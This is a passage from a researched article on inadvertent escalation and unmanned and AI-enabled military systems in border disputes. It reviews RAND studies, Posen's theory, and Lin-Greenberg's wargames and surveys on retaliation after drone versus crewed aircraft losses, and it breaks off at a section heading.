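# Military AI, inadvertent escalation and unmanned systems in border conflicts

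## What is inadvertent escalation, and where do unmanned systems come in?

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It can be deliberate, accidental or inadvertent. It is inadvertent when a government orders something it considers routine and its rival takes the act as the start of a different kind of conflict. Strategists developed the idea of inadvertent escalation during the Cold War, mainly to understand how a conventional war between the United States and the Soviet Union might turn nuclear. Inadvertent escalation is now also a concern with unmanned systems, which are vehicles and weapons with no crew aboard. Armies and rebel groups send them over disputed frontiers and use them in civil wars, and some newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that pilots and gunners used to do.

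Researchers disagree about how unmanned systems affect a crisis. Some expect restraint because shooting down a drone kills nobody, which gives a leader less to avenge. Others expect more incidents because a state may take more risks when it has no pilot to lose. Testing either view requires first defining escalation and deciding how to tell an intended step from a mistake.

### Thresholds, and why the ladder misleads

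*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold. Later writers still use this definition. A threshold is a line whose crossing one side treats as a change in the kind of conflict, whether or not the other side knows of it. More violence is therefore not always escalation. A bombing campaign can grow for weeks without crossing a threshold if neither side sees anything new in it, but a single small act can cross one if either side sees it as changing the kind of war being fought.

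Thresholds are hard to identify because they are subjective. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Morgan and colleagues point out that leaders often have no settled view of an act until somebody commits it, so better intelligence would not always prevent such surprises.

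Escalation depends as much on the opponent's reaction as on the initial act. Richard Smoke's definition in *War: Controlling Escalation* (1977), a standard work, reflects this, as quoted in Kirkus Reviews. Put simply, an actor escalates by crossing a "saliency" (a conspicuous limit on the current war) without being able to know how the act and the opponent's reply will combine to invite further crossings. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, adds that the reply often does more than match the original act. The injured side may want to recover lost ground or show that its rival does not dictate the terms. Escalation can also be one-sided, when the opponent cannot respond or chooses not to.

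Vertical escalation makes a conflict more intense, through new weapons, new kinds of target or more frequent attacks. Horizontal escalation makes it wider, typically by spreading the fighting into territory the combatants had left alone. A drone strike on a fuel depot deep inside a neighbouring country could be both. RAND's 2008 study adds a political dimension for changes such as larger war aims or looser rules about harming civilians, but warns that sorting acts into these categories does not explain much. It is usually more useful to know why an actor crossed a line and whether it knew the line was there.

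The best-known picture of escalation is the ladder in Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965), which has 44 rungs running from the first signs of a crisis to all-out nuclear war. The ladder is useful as a list of options, but it assumes that both sides see the same rungs, rank them in the same order and agree on which one they have reached. It also implies that escalation is controlled, and as Morgan and colleagues put it, "you cannot fall up a ladder." They compare escalation instead to crossing a treacherous slope, where a slip takes you towards the worst outcome at the bottom. More than half of Kahn's rungs involve nuclear weapons and only a few cover conventional fighting, so the ladder offers almost no guidance to a commander who finds an unarmed drone over a border post.

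### One drone, three explanations

*Dangerous Thresholds* distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when an actor intends to escalate, or at least knows that an action will escalate the conflict and takes it anyway. It is inadvertent when the actor takes an action intentionally but does not foresee that it will escalate the conflict. It is accidental when it results from an act nobody intended, such as a malfunction or a mistaken shot.

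They differ little on the ground, as an invented case shows. Two states face each other across a river. A surveillance drone from the western state turns up four kilometres inside the eastern one, and eastern gunners shoot it down.

Perhaps the western general staff ordered the flight knowing that the east treats any military aircraft over its soil as a violation of its sovereignty. It wanted to show the east that it knew where the east's artillery was. That would be deliberate escalation, of the kind RAND calls suggestive, because the flight was meant to send a signal.

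Alternatively, the staff ordered the same flight, believing the east would treat an unarmed, uncrewed aircraft as routine surveillance. They meant to cross the border but misjudged the east's threshold for escalation, so the escalation was inadvertent.

Alternatively, the staff ordered a patrol along its own bank, but a jammer drowned out the satellite signal the drone used to navigate, and it drifted east. This is accidental escalation, in which Morgan and colleagues expressly include forces that stray over a boundary. The eastern army may even have been running the jammer to protect its own troops.

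A fourth version, in which a local commander sends the drone across against the wishes of the capital, is harder to classify. The commander intended the flight, but RAND counts such cases as accidents because national leaders did not want the act and the remedy is discipline and clear orders. If the east treats the crossing as unimportant, no escalation has occurred in any of these versions.

They all look alike from the eastern bank. Attribution, which means establishing who launched a drone and whether they meant it to go where it went, takes time, and wreckage may reveal who launched it without revealing what they intended. Mazarr and colleagues expect a state in this position to presume intent more often than not, especially in a war or an intense crisis. If the east then shells the launch site, it escalates deliberately in response to a provocation that nobody intended. The incident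 now involves two mechanisms of escalation, and the west, which knows that its drone got lost, may see the shelling as unprovoked.

Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation require different remedies. Threats can deter a state from escalating on purpose, but they don't help when a state doesn't realize it is escalating. That state needs to learn where its rival's thresholds lie. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, trained operators and sensible rules of engagement, the orders governing when forces may fire. These remedies can also conflict. Measures meant to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely, and reassurances meant to prevent misreading may persuade a bold opponent that it can push harder.

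### Posen's argument and the security dilemma

Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, gave the fullest account of inadvertent escalation, first in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and then in a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He studied a hypothetical war between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. NATO aircraft would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars so that they could fly safely, and NATO navies would have hunted Soviet submarines in the Arctic Ocean, including those that carried ballistic missiles. Each operation made sense in conventional terms, but together they would have damaged Moscow's early-warning system and reduced the nuclear force it counted on for retaliation. Soviet leaders might then have concluded that an American first strike was coming, or soon would be possible, and used nuclear weapons while they still had them. The pressure to escalate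 would have come from ordinary military operations rather than from madness or error.

Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, sets out Posen's argument that inadvertent escalation has three causes: the confusion of war, offensive military doctrine and the security dilemma. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours cannot tell whether the new weapons are for defence or attack, so they assume the worst and arm or mobilise, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. A border drone fits this pattern because the camera that watches for infiltrators can also find targets for artillery, and the people below cannot tell which it is doing.

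Scholars disagree about how likely inadvertent escalation is. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, applied similar reasoning to a hypothetical conventional war between China and the United States. She found that China could reasonably come to fear for its nuclear deterrent and might see limited nuclear use as its least bad response. A later article in the same journal, *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, examined three possible routes to nuclear escalation in such a war, including unauthorised or accidental use, and judged the risk "extremely low".

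Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, objects more broadly that truly inadvertent wars are rare. He argues that leaders usually find a way to de-escalate and that crossing a red line need not lead to war. For example, an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers with a drone in January 2024, and the United States and Iran did not go to war over it. Lin-Greenberg also proposed the thesis of remote-controlled restraint, that attacks on drones provoke weaker retaliation than attacks on crewed platforms.

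The historical point is strong, but it concerns the outbreak of wars. RAND's definition also covers escalation within a war and crises that escalate a little and then stop, and there are real examples of these. China entered the Korean War in 1950 after American leaders had considered the possibility and dismissed it. Historians long assumed that the advance of United Nations forces towards the Yalu River had provoked Beijing. Research on Chinese records suggests that Beijing's threshold was the 38th parallel, much further south.

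Inadvertent wars may also be rare partly because leaders fear them. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) takes up the old argument that nuclear powers avoid fighting each other because any conventional war might slip out of control. If that is right, the rarity of inadvertent wars does not show that the danger is small.

Schram's model also shows why the length of a conflict matters. Let p be the defender's chance of winning a conventional war. Fighting ends in a nuclear exchange at a rate n, and ends conventionally at a rate α / (p(1 − p)), which is lowest when the two sides are evenly matched. The chance that the war finishes in a nuclear exchange is then

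n / (n + α / (p(1 − p))).

If n is a tenth of α, a value chosen only for illustration, an even contest (p = 0.5) ends in a nuclear exchange about 2.4 per cent of the time, and a lopsided one (p = 0.9) about 0.9 per cent. The even war is riskier because it lasts longer, which leaves more time for things to go wrong. Schram's examples include a misread map and a malfunctioning GPS receiver. The rates are assumed rather than measured, and the model covers only nuclear-armed states, but the reasoning about time should also apply to thresholds below nuclear use. When drones fly along a frontier every night for years, there are many chances for one to end up in the wrong place.

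### Border disputes, civil wars and spillover

In a border dispute, two governments claim the same land or disagree about where the border runs. Each has an army and can answer for what that army does. But the most obvious threshold is the border itself, and the two sides draw it in different places. When a drone flies over a contested valley, one government considers it to be in its own airspace and the other considers it an intrusion, and both may be sincere.

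A civil war is fought within one state, usually between a government and one or more armed groups. A government that flies drones over its own territory crosses no international border, so escalation tends to be vertical, meaning that a party uses a new weapon or attacks a kind of target that the parties had previously spared. Morgan and colleagues note that civil wars approach unlimited war more often than low-stakes wars between states do. They also find escalation harder to manage with non-state groups, because managing it depends heavily on deterrence and it is difficult to threaten people one cannot find.

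A civil war that spills over a border combines these problems. Fighters take shelter in a neighbouring country and the government's drones follow them, or rebels launch drones from that country's territory. This is horizontal escalation, and it can draw in a government that had no part in the war. That government has to work out whether a drone came from the other state or the rebels and whom to hold responsible, possibly while also disputing the border with that state.

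### From remote pilots to AI advisers

Unmanned systems differ mainly in how much a person does between launch and impact. With a remotely piloted drone, a person controls the aircraft from a distance and can turn it around while the control link works. A one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target, and is called a loitering munition if it can wait over an area first. Operators steer some of these drones to the target and send others to coordinates set before launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An AI decision-support system is software that finds targets, ranks them or proposes actions for a human to accept or reject, and any weapon then used may well have a crew.

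The three mechanisms become harder to apply further along this range. If an autonomous weapon attacks the class of target its commander chose, and the neighbour turns out to regard that class as off limits, the escalation is inadvertent. If the weapon mistakes a school bus for a missile launcher, the commander intended the mission but not the attack, and the escalation is better described as accidental. A commander who accepts a mistaken recommendation from decision-support software orders a deliberate strike on false grounds. RAND's 2008 study noted that deliberate escalation based on false information resembles an accident in some respects. It also called it almost axiomatic that people escalate with weapons and weapons do not escalate by themselves. That claim is harder to defend now that a weapon can pick its own target, perhaps faster than a commander can intervene.

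There is much less evidence on military AI than on remotely piloted drones. Researchers have run experiments on how people respond to the loss of these drones, and several recent wars provide a record of their use. For AI, Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe plausible dangers: shorter decision times, opaque recommendations that push a commander towards acting, and autonomous systems that threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. They also call the ways in which military AI affects nuclear escalation "relatively underexplored".

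Remotely piloted drones are therefore the sensible place to start, and their most obvious novelty is that they carry no crew. One of the 15 factors in Mazarr and colleagues' framework for judging escalatory risk is whether an action would kill the rival's people in ways that add to the political urge to escalate. Shooting down an uncrewed aircraft is low risk by this measure. However, the measure doesn't account for whether the aircraft would have been sent at all if it had needed a crew.

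## Do states use force more readily when no crew is at risk?

In June 2017 Pakistani fighter jets shot down an Iranian drone deep inside Pakistan's airspace, one of several that crossed the border that year. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have flown such missions, but had rarely sent them across. In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) suggests that a growing drone fleet allowed Iran to start operations it had been unwilling to start with pilots. Iran may also have had new reasons to watch Pakistan in 2017, so the case proves little by itself. It does illustrate the common worry that drones lead governments to use force where they would otherwise have held back.

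### The cost argument

A government weighs the possible gains of a military operation against the possible losses. A dead or captured crew is one of the most painful losses, because the government has to explain it at home and may come under pressure to avenge it. A government that sends a drone instead doesn't have to weigh that risk.

Suppose a government is considering an air strike on a weapons depot across a disputed border. It values success at 100 units and puts the chance of success at 50 per cent. Munitions, equipment and diplomatic trouble will cost 20. There is also a 50 per cent chance that the defenders shoot the aircraft down, and the government puts the political cost of losing a crew at 80. With a crew aboard, the expected value of the strike is

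0.5 × 100 − 20 − 0.5 × 80 = −10,

so the government rejects it. With a drone that has the same chance of success, the value is

0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30,

and the strike goes ahead. The drone could even be much worse at the job. At a 30 per cent chance of success the strike would still be worth 10, and the government would lose interest only below 20 per cent.

Many operations would be unaffected. If a strike is worth 60 before the government counts the risk to the crew, it will go ahead with or without a pilot. If it is worth less than zero, the government won't carry it out even with a drone. In this example, drones add only the operations worth between 0 and 40 before the crew is counted. The argument therefore depends on how many such operations governments are considering and how much they want to avoid losing crews.

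Whether a state uses force more readily without a crew at risk also depends on what the other side does. Woodhams and Borrie, in *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis* (2018), a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warn that armed drones may lower the political threshold for force by making it seem low-risk. A state that sends no crew can still suffer retaliation. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace and then bombed the Iranian positions in Syria that it believed had launched the drone. If the government in the example expects to lose more than 30 from retaliation, it should reject the drone strike too. If it forgets to include retaliation, it may escalate inadvertently.

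Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects governments to use force more often as machines reduce the risk of casualties, partly because they will have less need to win political support at home before acting. He also expects the resulting conflicts to be less decisive. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) extend the argument about casualties to autonomous weapons. They expect well-matched rivals to fight more low-intensity conflicts, any of which could grow into a wider war.

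### Cheaper fighting and the terms of a settlement

States do not necessarily fight more when they have less to lose by fighting. War is wasteful, so there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer. Gartzke builds on James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which examines why rivals sometimes fail to find that settlement.

Suppose two states, west and east, dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would suffer losses worth 20 in the fighting. Each can therefore expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so neither has a reason to attack if both hold at least 30. The west now replaces its crews with drones, which cuts its losses to 5 and raises what it can expect from a war to 45. If it holds only 40, it now has a reason to attack. But if the east can see this, it will do better to move the border and hand over another 5,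 because that leaves it with 55, while it could expect only 30 from a war.

This requires the east to know how far the west's cost of war has fallen. If the east still thinks that cost is 20, it will see no reason to give up anything, and the west may attack. The west can't solve the problem just by announcing its true cost, because it would have an incentive to make the same announcement if it were bluffing. Fearon's account also includes disputes over things that the parties can't divide, and agreements that nobody can enforce. Unenforceable agreements could matter a good deal where one side is building up a drone fleet. If the east expects the west to make larger demands once it has more drones, it may prefer to fight now.

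Buying drones has also narrowed the range of settlements that would keep the peace. The west would previously have accepted any division that gave it between 30 and 70, but now it must receive between 45 and 70, so a misjudged offer is more likely to fall outside the range. In a review of Lin-Greenberg's later book on drones, Amer Alnajar notes that Lin-Greenberg concedes this point but omits it from his caveats when he suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports.

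Drones may also reduce some of the uncertainty that causes wars. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, made this case in *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research centre. Surveillance drones can show each side what the other is doing along a contested border, which may "promote peace to some degree". This would help most when the fear is of a surprise attack, because drones can count tanks but are much less useful for judging what losses a rival would accept to keep territory.

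### Are cheap threats believable?

A state can get its way without fighting if its threats are believable. The traditional view is that threats are most convincing when the state has something to lose by making them. A government that sends thousands of soldiers to a border shows that it cares about the dispute, because a bluffing government would be less willing to put them at risk.

By this reasoning, a drone is a poor signal of resolve. Gartzke argues that sending machines reveals little about a state's willingness to suffer, and may suggest that it doesn't care enough to risk anything more than machines. A weaker opponent then has reason to hold out and see whether the stronger side loses interest. It also has reason to look for another way to hurt the stronger side, and Gartzke fears that this will make attacking civilians more tempting.

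Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* (Stanford News), she argues that as wars grow longer, resolve becomes "more about sustaining than initiating action". A state can keep drones flying for years at little cost, so its threat to continue fighting is easier to believe. Drones can also make precise punishment more certain and leave the target with most of the losses. Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017, and concluded that high-cost threats were less credible than theorists had assumed.

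Her claim covers only states with armed drones confronting opponents that have none. It concerns advanced drones then in development, essentially fighter jets without pilots, rather than the slower Predators and Reapers the United States was already flying. *The drone revolution?* extends the argument to rebels, with Yemen's Houthi movement as an early example of a group that successfully coerced an intervening state.

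Zegart and Gartzke are partly talking about different threats. Low costs make a state's threat to continue a bombing campaign more believable, but its drones are no evidence that it would carry out a threat to send in its army if the bombing failed. Many border disputes involve the second kind of threat, because the weaker side can shoot back and may have drones too. About 100 countries now have access to military drones, according to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025), so the one-sided contests Zegart had in mind may be getting rarer.

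If Zegart is right, some drones will achieve their purpose without firing. But if Gartzke is right, a state that relies on drones may have to use force more often because its opponents don't believe its threats.

### What officers and the public would approve

*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reports a survey experiment that tested whether people judge a military operation differently when no crew is at risk. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, ran the experiment in 2016 with 259 members of the American public, 263 members of the Indian public and 656 people it recruited as experts, 48 per cent of whom had some military service. CNAS randomly assigned respondents to read about either drones or crewed aircraft. The questions were otherwise identical, and all concerned a territorial dispute involving the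 respondent's country or a close ally.

One question was about sending aircraft into the disputed territory with a 50 per cent chance that they would be shot down. All three groups were significantly more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Among the American public, almost 52 per cent approved of sending drones, and CNAS writes that support "dropped by 10 percent" for crewed aircraft. That figure is doubtful because CNAS calls the gap significant, and a ten-point gap would not be statistically significant with about 130 people in each half of the sample. CNAS also describes the 27-point gap on the next question as "much smaller". It may have meant that support dropped to 10 per cent.

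The next question was about shooting down the other country's aircraft over the disputed territory. Among Americans, 72 per cent approved if it was a drone and 45 per cent if it had a crew. The experts also preferred shooting at drones. The Indian public also slightly preferred this, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the last scenario, the adversary had already shot down an aircraft from the respondent's country, whose military proposed shooting down the next military plane the adversary sent, crewed or not. Only 23 per cent of Americans approved after the loss of a drone, compared with 64 per cent after the loss of a crewed aircraft. The experts answered much as the American public did. Indians were considerably more willing than either group to escalate over a lost drone, and their answers again did not differ significantly between drones and crewed aircraft. CNAS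 suggests that long experience of the Kashmir dispute may explain this. That explanation is a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that American results apply to the borders where drones are most likely to cause trouble.

The American and Indian public samples came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks and did not represent either country. Approving a plan in a survey is also much easier than ordering it. Lin-Greenberg's dissertation gets a little closer to real decisions by including 78 American military officers. He told them that a rival state was developing chemical weapons and asked whether they would advise launching an operation to destroy the production facility. He told all of them to expect a moderate likelihood of success and a 50 per cent chance that the enemy would attack the American force. Of the officers given a plan that used drones, 63 per cent would have advised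 launching it, compared with 31 per cent for crewed bombers and 8 per cent for special operations forces on the ground. Each group had only about 26 officers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

The public was less consistent. When Lin-Greenberg put the same choice to 303 American adults, 57 per cent would have launched the operation with drones, 52 per cent with bombers and 61 per cent with ground forces, and the differences were not significant. He then asked 1,609 adults to rate their approval of the plan from 1 to 5, and also varied its chance of success.

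| Force used | Low chance of success | High chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | 2.24 | 3.29 |
| Crewed aircraft | 2.44 | 3.53 |
| Drones | 2.87 | 3.91 |

Drones were the most popular option at either level of risk, but replacing crewed aircraft with drones added only about 0.4 points, while raising the chance of success added more than a full point. People preferred a crewed mission that would probably succeed to a drone mission that would probably fail. The absence of a crew makes force more acceptable, but people still care whether the operation will work. More than a third of the officers offered drones still declined to launch.

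In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) draws on these surveys, along with wargames and historical cases, and concludes that drones make the use of force more frequent but less likely to escalate. Alnajar objects that Lin-Greenberg never combines the two effects to show whether overall violence rises or falls.

The CNAS figures for the American public allow a rough estimate of the overall risk if we treat each approval rate as the probability that a government takes that step. The chance that a drone flight takes place, gets shot down and leads to escalation is then 0.52 × 0.72 × 0.23, or about 9 per cent. For a crewed flight, the chance is 0.42 × 0.45 × 0.64, or about 12 per cent, if 42 per cent approve of the flight, and about 3 per cent if only 10 per cent do. Drones would therefore either reduce the overall risk by more than a quarter or triple it, depending on the approval rate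 for the crewed flight, which the CNAS text leaves in doubt. Approval rates are not really probabilities, but the calculation shows why milder responses to each incident don't guarantee a safer border.

### A model of war over a third country

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) approaches the question through game theory, which models choices that depend on what others are expected to do. Its model covers a confrontation between major powers over a third country, involving autonomous weapons. RAND published the paper, a doctoral dissertation submitted in August 2023, in July 2026.

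According to the paper, advances in these weapons may make war more likely by improving a state's chances of success, reducing the economic costs of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting. None of these effects is guaranteed, but in the air strike example, each would give America's competitors a slightly stronger incentive to use force against the third country.

The same technology can help a defender. The author advises the United States to concentrate on improving its chances of success and lowering the costs of mobilising, because both would make its commitment to the third country more credible. Reducing the economic costs of fighting is a lower priority. This differs from Zegart's view that low-cost fighting makes threats believable, though she was writing about much less equal opponents.

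The dissertation also tested public opinion in Russia. Robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention in the proposed scenario, and moral arguments had the most influence. If voters' fear of casualties were the main restraint on governments, robots should have raised support, so the result counts against that version of the argument, at least for Russia and this scenario. It does not show whether Russian leaders, who make the decision, would be more willing to fight with machines.

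### Evidence from actual disputes

In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued that drones would not be decisive in conflicts between states because air defences could shoot them down. In a summary for the defence website War on the Rocks, they expected the drones of the time to have "a minimal impact on interstate relations".

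Being easy to shoot down limits what a drone can achieve in a war, but it is less of an obstacle to sending one over a border, since the sender may be prepared to lose it. Woodhams and Borrie accepted that the drones of 2018 might be of limited tactical use in a major war between states, but still thought they could make escalation harder to manage.

The obvious test is whether states that acquire drones get into more disputes. In *The Small-State Drone Advantage*, a master's thesis at Duke University, Hung (2024) examined pairs of countries that included at least one small state, year by year from 2000 to 2020. She found that possessing combat drones had no statistically significant effect on the occurrence of international crises, including crises without fighting.

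The result is too imprecise to answer the question. In Hung's simplest model, pairs without combat drones had a crisis in about 3.8 per cent of years. After she controlled for wealth, military capability, type of government and alliances, possessing drones added an estimated 0.9 percentage points. The standard error was 2.3 points, so the data are compatible with drones preventing nearly all crises or more than doubling their number. Hung also suggests that drones may deter attacks on some small states and embolden others, which could leave an average effect close to zero.

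The design has problems too. Hung counted a state as having drones only from the year it first used them in combat, so a state that bought armed drones and never fired them would count as having none. Her sample included only countries that had been in a crisis, which would exclude any that drones had kept out of crises. The alliance data end in 2012, and the model with controls uses fewer than half the observations in the simpler one, so it probably misses much of the period when small states were acquiring armed drones.

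States don't acquire drones at random, and a larger sample would not fix that. *Droning On* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2017) found that countries with territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones, so a simple comparison could make drones look like the cause of conflict when the dispute came first. *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) covered armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that status-seeking states were more likely to pursue them. Non-democracies were also more likely to do so from 2011 onwards, after China began exporting armed drones. China's entry into the market might serve as a partial test, since it made drones easier to obtain for reasons unrelated to any particular border. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the drones from other changes in the countries that acquired them.

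*Do armed drones counter terrorism or are they counterproductive* covers more drone owners, the eighteen countries that had armed drones, but it measures how much terrorism they experienced rather than how readily they used force. Lin-Greenberg considered large statistical studies a poor way to examine escalation because so little information about drone operations is public. The gap is even larger for the argument that states use force more readily when no crew is at risk. A proper test would require records of operations that governments considered and then abandoned because a pilot might die.

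## Does losing a drone provoke less retaliation than losing a crew?

When a state shoots down a rival's military aircraft, the rival's response largely determines whether the incident escalates. Lin-Greenberg's thesis of remote-controlled restraint is that governments respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) explains the reasoning and tests it on people with military experience.

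The thesis compares a drone with a crewed aircraft doing the same job in a crisis short of war, and it could still be true if drones make crises more common.

### Calculation and anger

Lin-Greenberg gives two reasons to expect restraint after the loss of a drone. The first is that governments calculate how to respond. A government retaliates partly to prevent the next attack, by destroying the weapons responsible or showing that attacks will be punished, and partly to avoid looking weak. It also wants to avoid provoking a larger reply, so it tends to match its response to its loss. A Predator drone costs just over $4 million and a comparable crewed plane, the MC-12, costs $17 million, though the crew usually matters far more than the price. If the loss is small enough, the government may respond with only a diplomatic protest or not at all.

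The second reason is that losing a machine rarely makes people as angry as a killing does. People who are angry about a killing want to punish whoever did it and worry less about the risks. The loss of a drone is also easier to hide, because the other side has no prisoner to show on television.

If restraint after losing a drone comes mainly from calculation, it should weaken when the drone is expensive or the state has too few drones to risk losing another. These factors should matter much less if restraint comes mainly from the absence of anger.

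### Seven wargames

Lin-Greenberg ran the wargames at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in the autumn of 2017 (*Game of Drones*, 2019). He recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draft a response for a senior commander.

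In the invented crisis, the fictional country of Dakastan, an American ally, was disputing a resource-rich border region with its fictional neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

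None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike on Katunia. Their proposals included condemning Katunia at the United Nations, threatening sanctions, moving reconnaissance flights back from the border and flying a show of force. All three teams that lost a crew planned strikes, and two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies.

The mood also differed between the drone and crewed teams. A participant whose team had lost a Predator joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", while an army colonel on a crewed team announced that "the gloves are off". But the teams spent most of their time on practical questions, such as how to prevent another attack and how Katunia would react. The drone teams also worried more about looking weak than Lin-Greenberg had expected. The games therefore support calculation more strongly than anger as the explanation for the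 difference in retaliation, which suggests that restraint would weaken as the losses became more serious.

Even the crewed teams tried to limit the damage. One chose to bomb aircraft hangars because it expected few people to be inside. In another, one member argued for destroying a whole company of launchers and another for holding fire. That team settled on attacking a single missile site from Dakastan's airspace. The third planned to attack only Katunian forces that got in the way of the recovery mission, so its strikes may not count as retaliation.

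This matters because there were so few games. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have planned strikes either way. Random assignment would put all three in the crewed games one time in 35. If only two teams count as having retaliated, the chance of both being in the crewed games is one in seven, so that result alone would be weak evidence of an effect. Lin-Greenberg says the sample is too small for statistical inference and treats the games mainly as a way to study how people make decisions.

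The games also tested only one loss and ended after the first response, and nobody played Katunia. One of the drone teams wanted fighter jets to escort later drone flights and threatened strikes if Katunia attacked again. After a second shootdown, that team would have had to carry out its threat or back down, and the escorts would have put pilots within range of the same missiles. A state that patrols a disputed border may lose drones every month, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could bring a harsher response, especially from a state with a small fleet.

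How well the results apply elsewhere is also unclear. All the teams were planning for an American commander, and Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would respond the same way. Planners also do not make the final decision, and elected leaders may worry more about public opinion, which could make them more cautious or more aggressive.

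### When the pilot survives

The wargames could not separate the effect of having a crew from the effect of four deaths. Lin-Greenberg separated them in a survey experiment for his dissertation. He told 78 American officers that a rival had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. The aircraft was either a Global Hawk drone or a crewed U-2 whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. The officers chose among doing nothing, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force near the rival country, and a limited air strike on the missile site. Lin-Greenberg also asked 1,609 members of the American public the same question.

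| Aircraft lost | Officers: air strike | Officers: strike or show of force | Public: air strike | Public: strike or show of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed, pilot killed | 57% | 81% | 27% | 47% |
| Crewed, pilot captured | 26% | 68% | 21% | 50% |
| Crewed, pilot rescued | 32% | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| Drone | 21% | 37% | 8% | 20% |

*The public figures combine versions of the question with a militarily weak rival and a strong one.*

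Officers were more than twice as likely to want a military response when the pilot died as when the rival destroyed a drone, but more than a third still wanted one after the loss of the drone. One lieutenant colonel wrote that the difference between the two kinds of aircraft should be "immaterial to the policy response".

The most informative comparison is between losing a drone and losing a crewed aircraft whose pilot is rescued, because nobody is killed or captured in either case. In groups of about 400 members of the public, 36 per cent wanted a military response when the pilot was rescued and 20 per cent when the aircraft was a drone, so they were clearly reacting to more than deaths and prisoners. Among the officers, the figures were ten out of 19 and seven out of 19, a gap that could easily be chance. Lin-Greenberg later ran a similar survey with 158 officers and again found that they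 favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft survived.

He suggests that firing on a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, whether or not the pilot gets out. The higher price of many crewed aircraft may also matter. If retaliation depends mainly on that willingness to kill, drones have an advantage that better ejection seats and quicker rescues could not fully reproduce.

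The surveys share some of the games' limits. The respondents reacted to a single loss. All of them were American, but Indians in the CNAS survey distinguished much less between drones and crewed aircraft.

### Shootdowns by Turkey and Iran

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace near Syria. Moscow denied losing an aircraft and took no visible action. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a Russian pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, and sent a warship with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean. It also imposed sanctions and moved to stop Russian tourists from visiting Turkey.

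Turkey shot down a Russian drone and then a Russian jet in the same area only weeks apart, which is about as close to a natural experiment as history is likely to provide. But the jet was a bigger loss even without the pilot, and it was the second aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months. Russia could also pretend that the drone belonged to someone else. That fits the idea that losing a drone provokes less retaliation, since a dead pilot makes denial much harder, but it means that restraint may depend on deniability. A government whose drone is obviously its own has less room to ignore the incident.

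In June 2019, Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone. President Donald Trump stressed that there had been "nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack. In *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, a response to Lin-Greenberg's book, Schleusener concludes that the absence of American casualties made it politically easier to step back.

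The United States still came close to striking Iran. Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had stopped a strike on three Iranian sites ten minutes before it was due. He said a general had told him to expect 150 deaths, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. His explanation closely matches Lin-Greenberg's thesis. But preparations for the strike had gone very far for an incident in which nobody had died, and a different president might have let it go ahead. No American crew was lost in a comparable incident that summer, so the comparison depends on Trump's account of his own reasoning.

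### American and Israeli history

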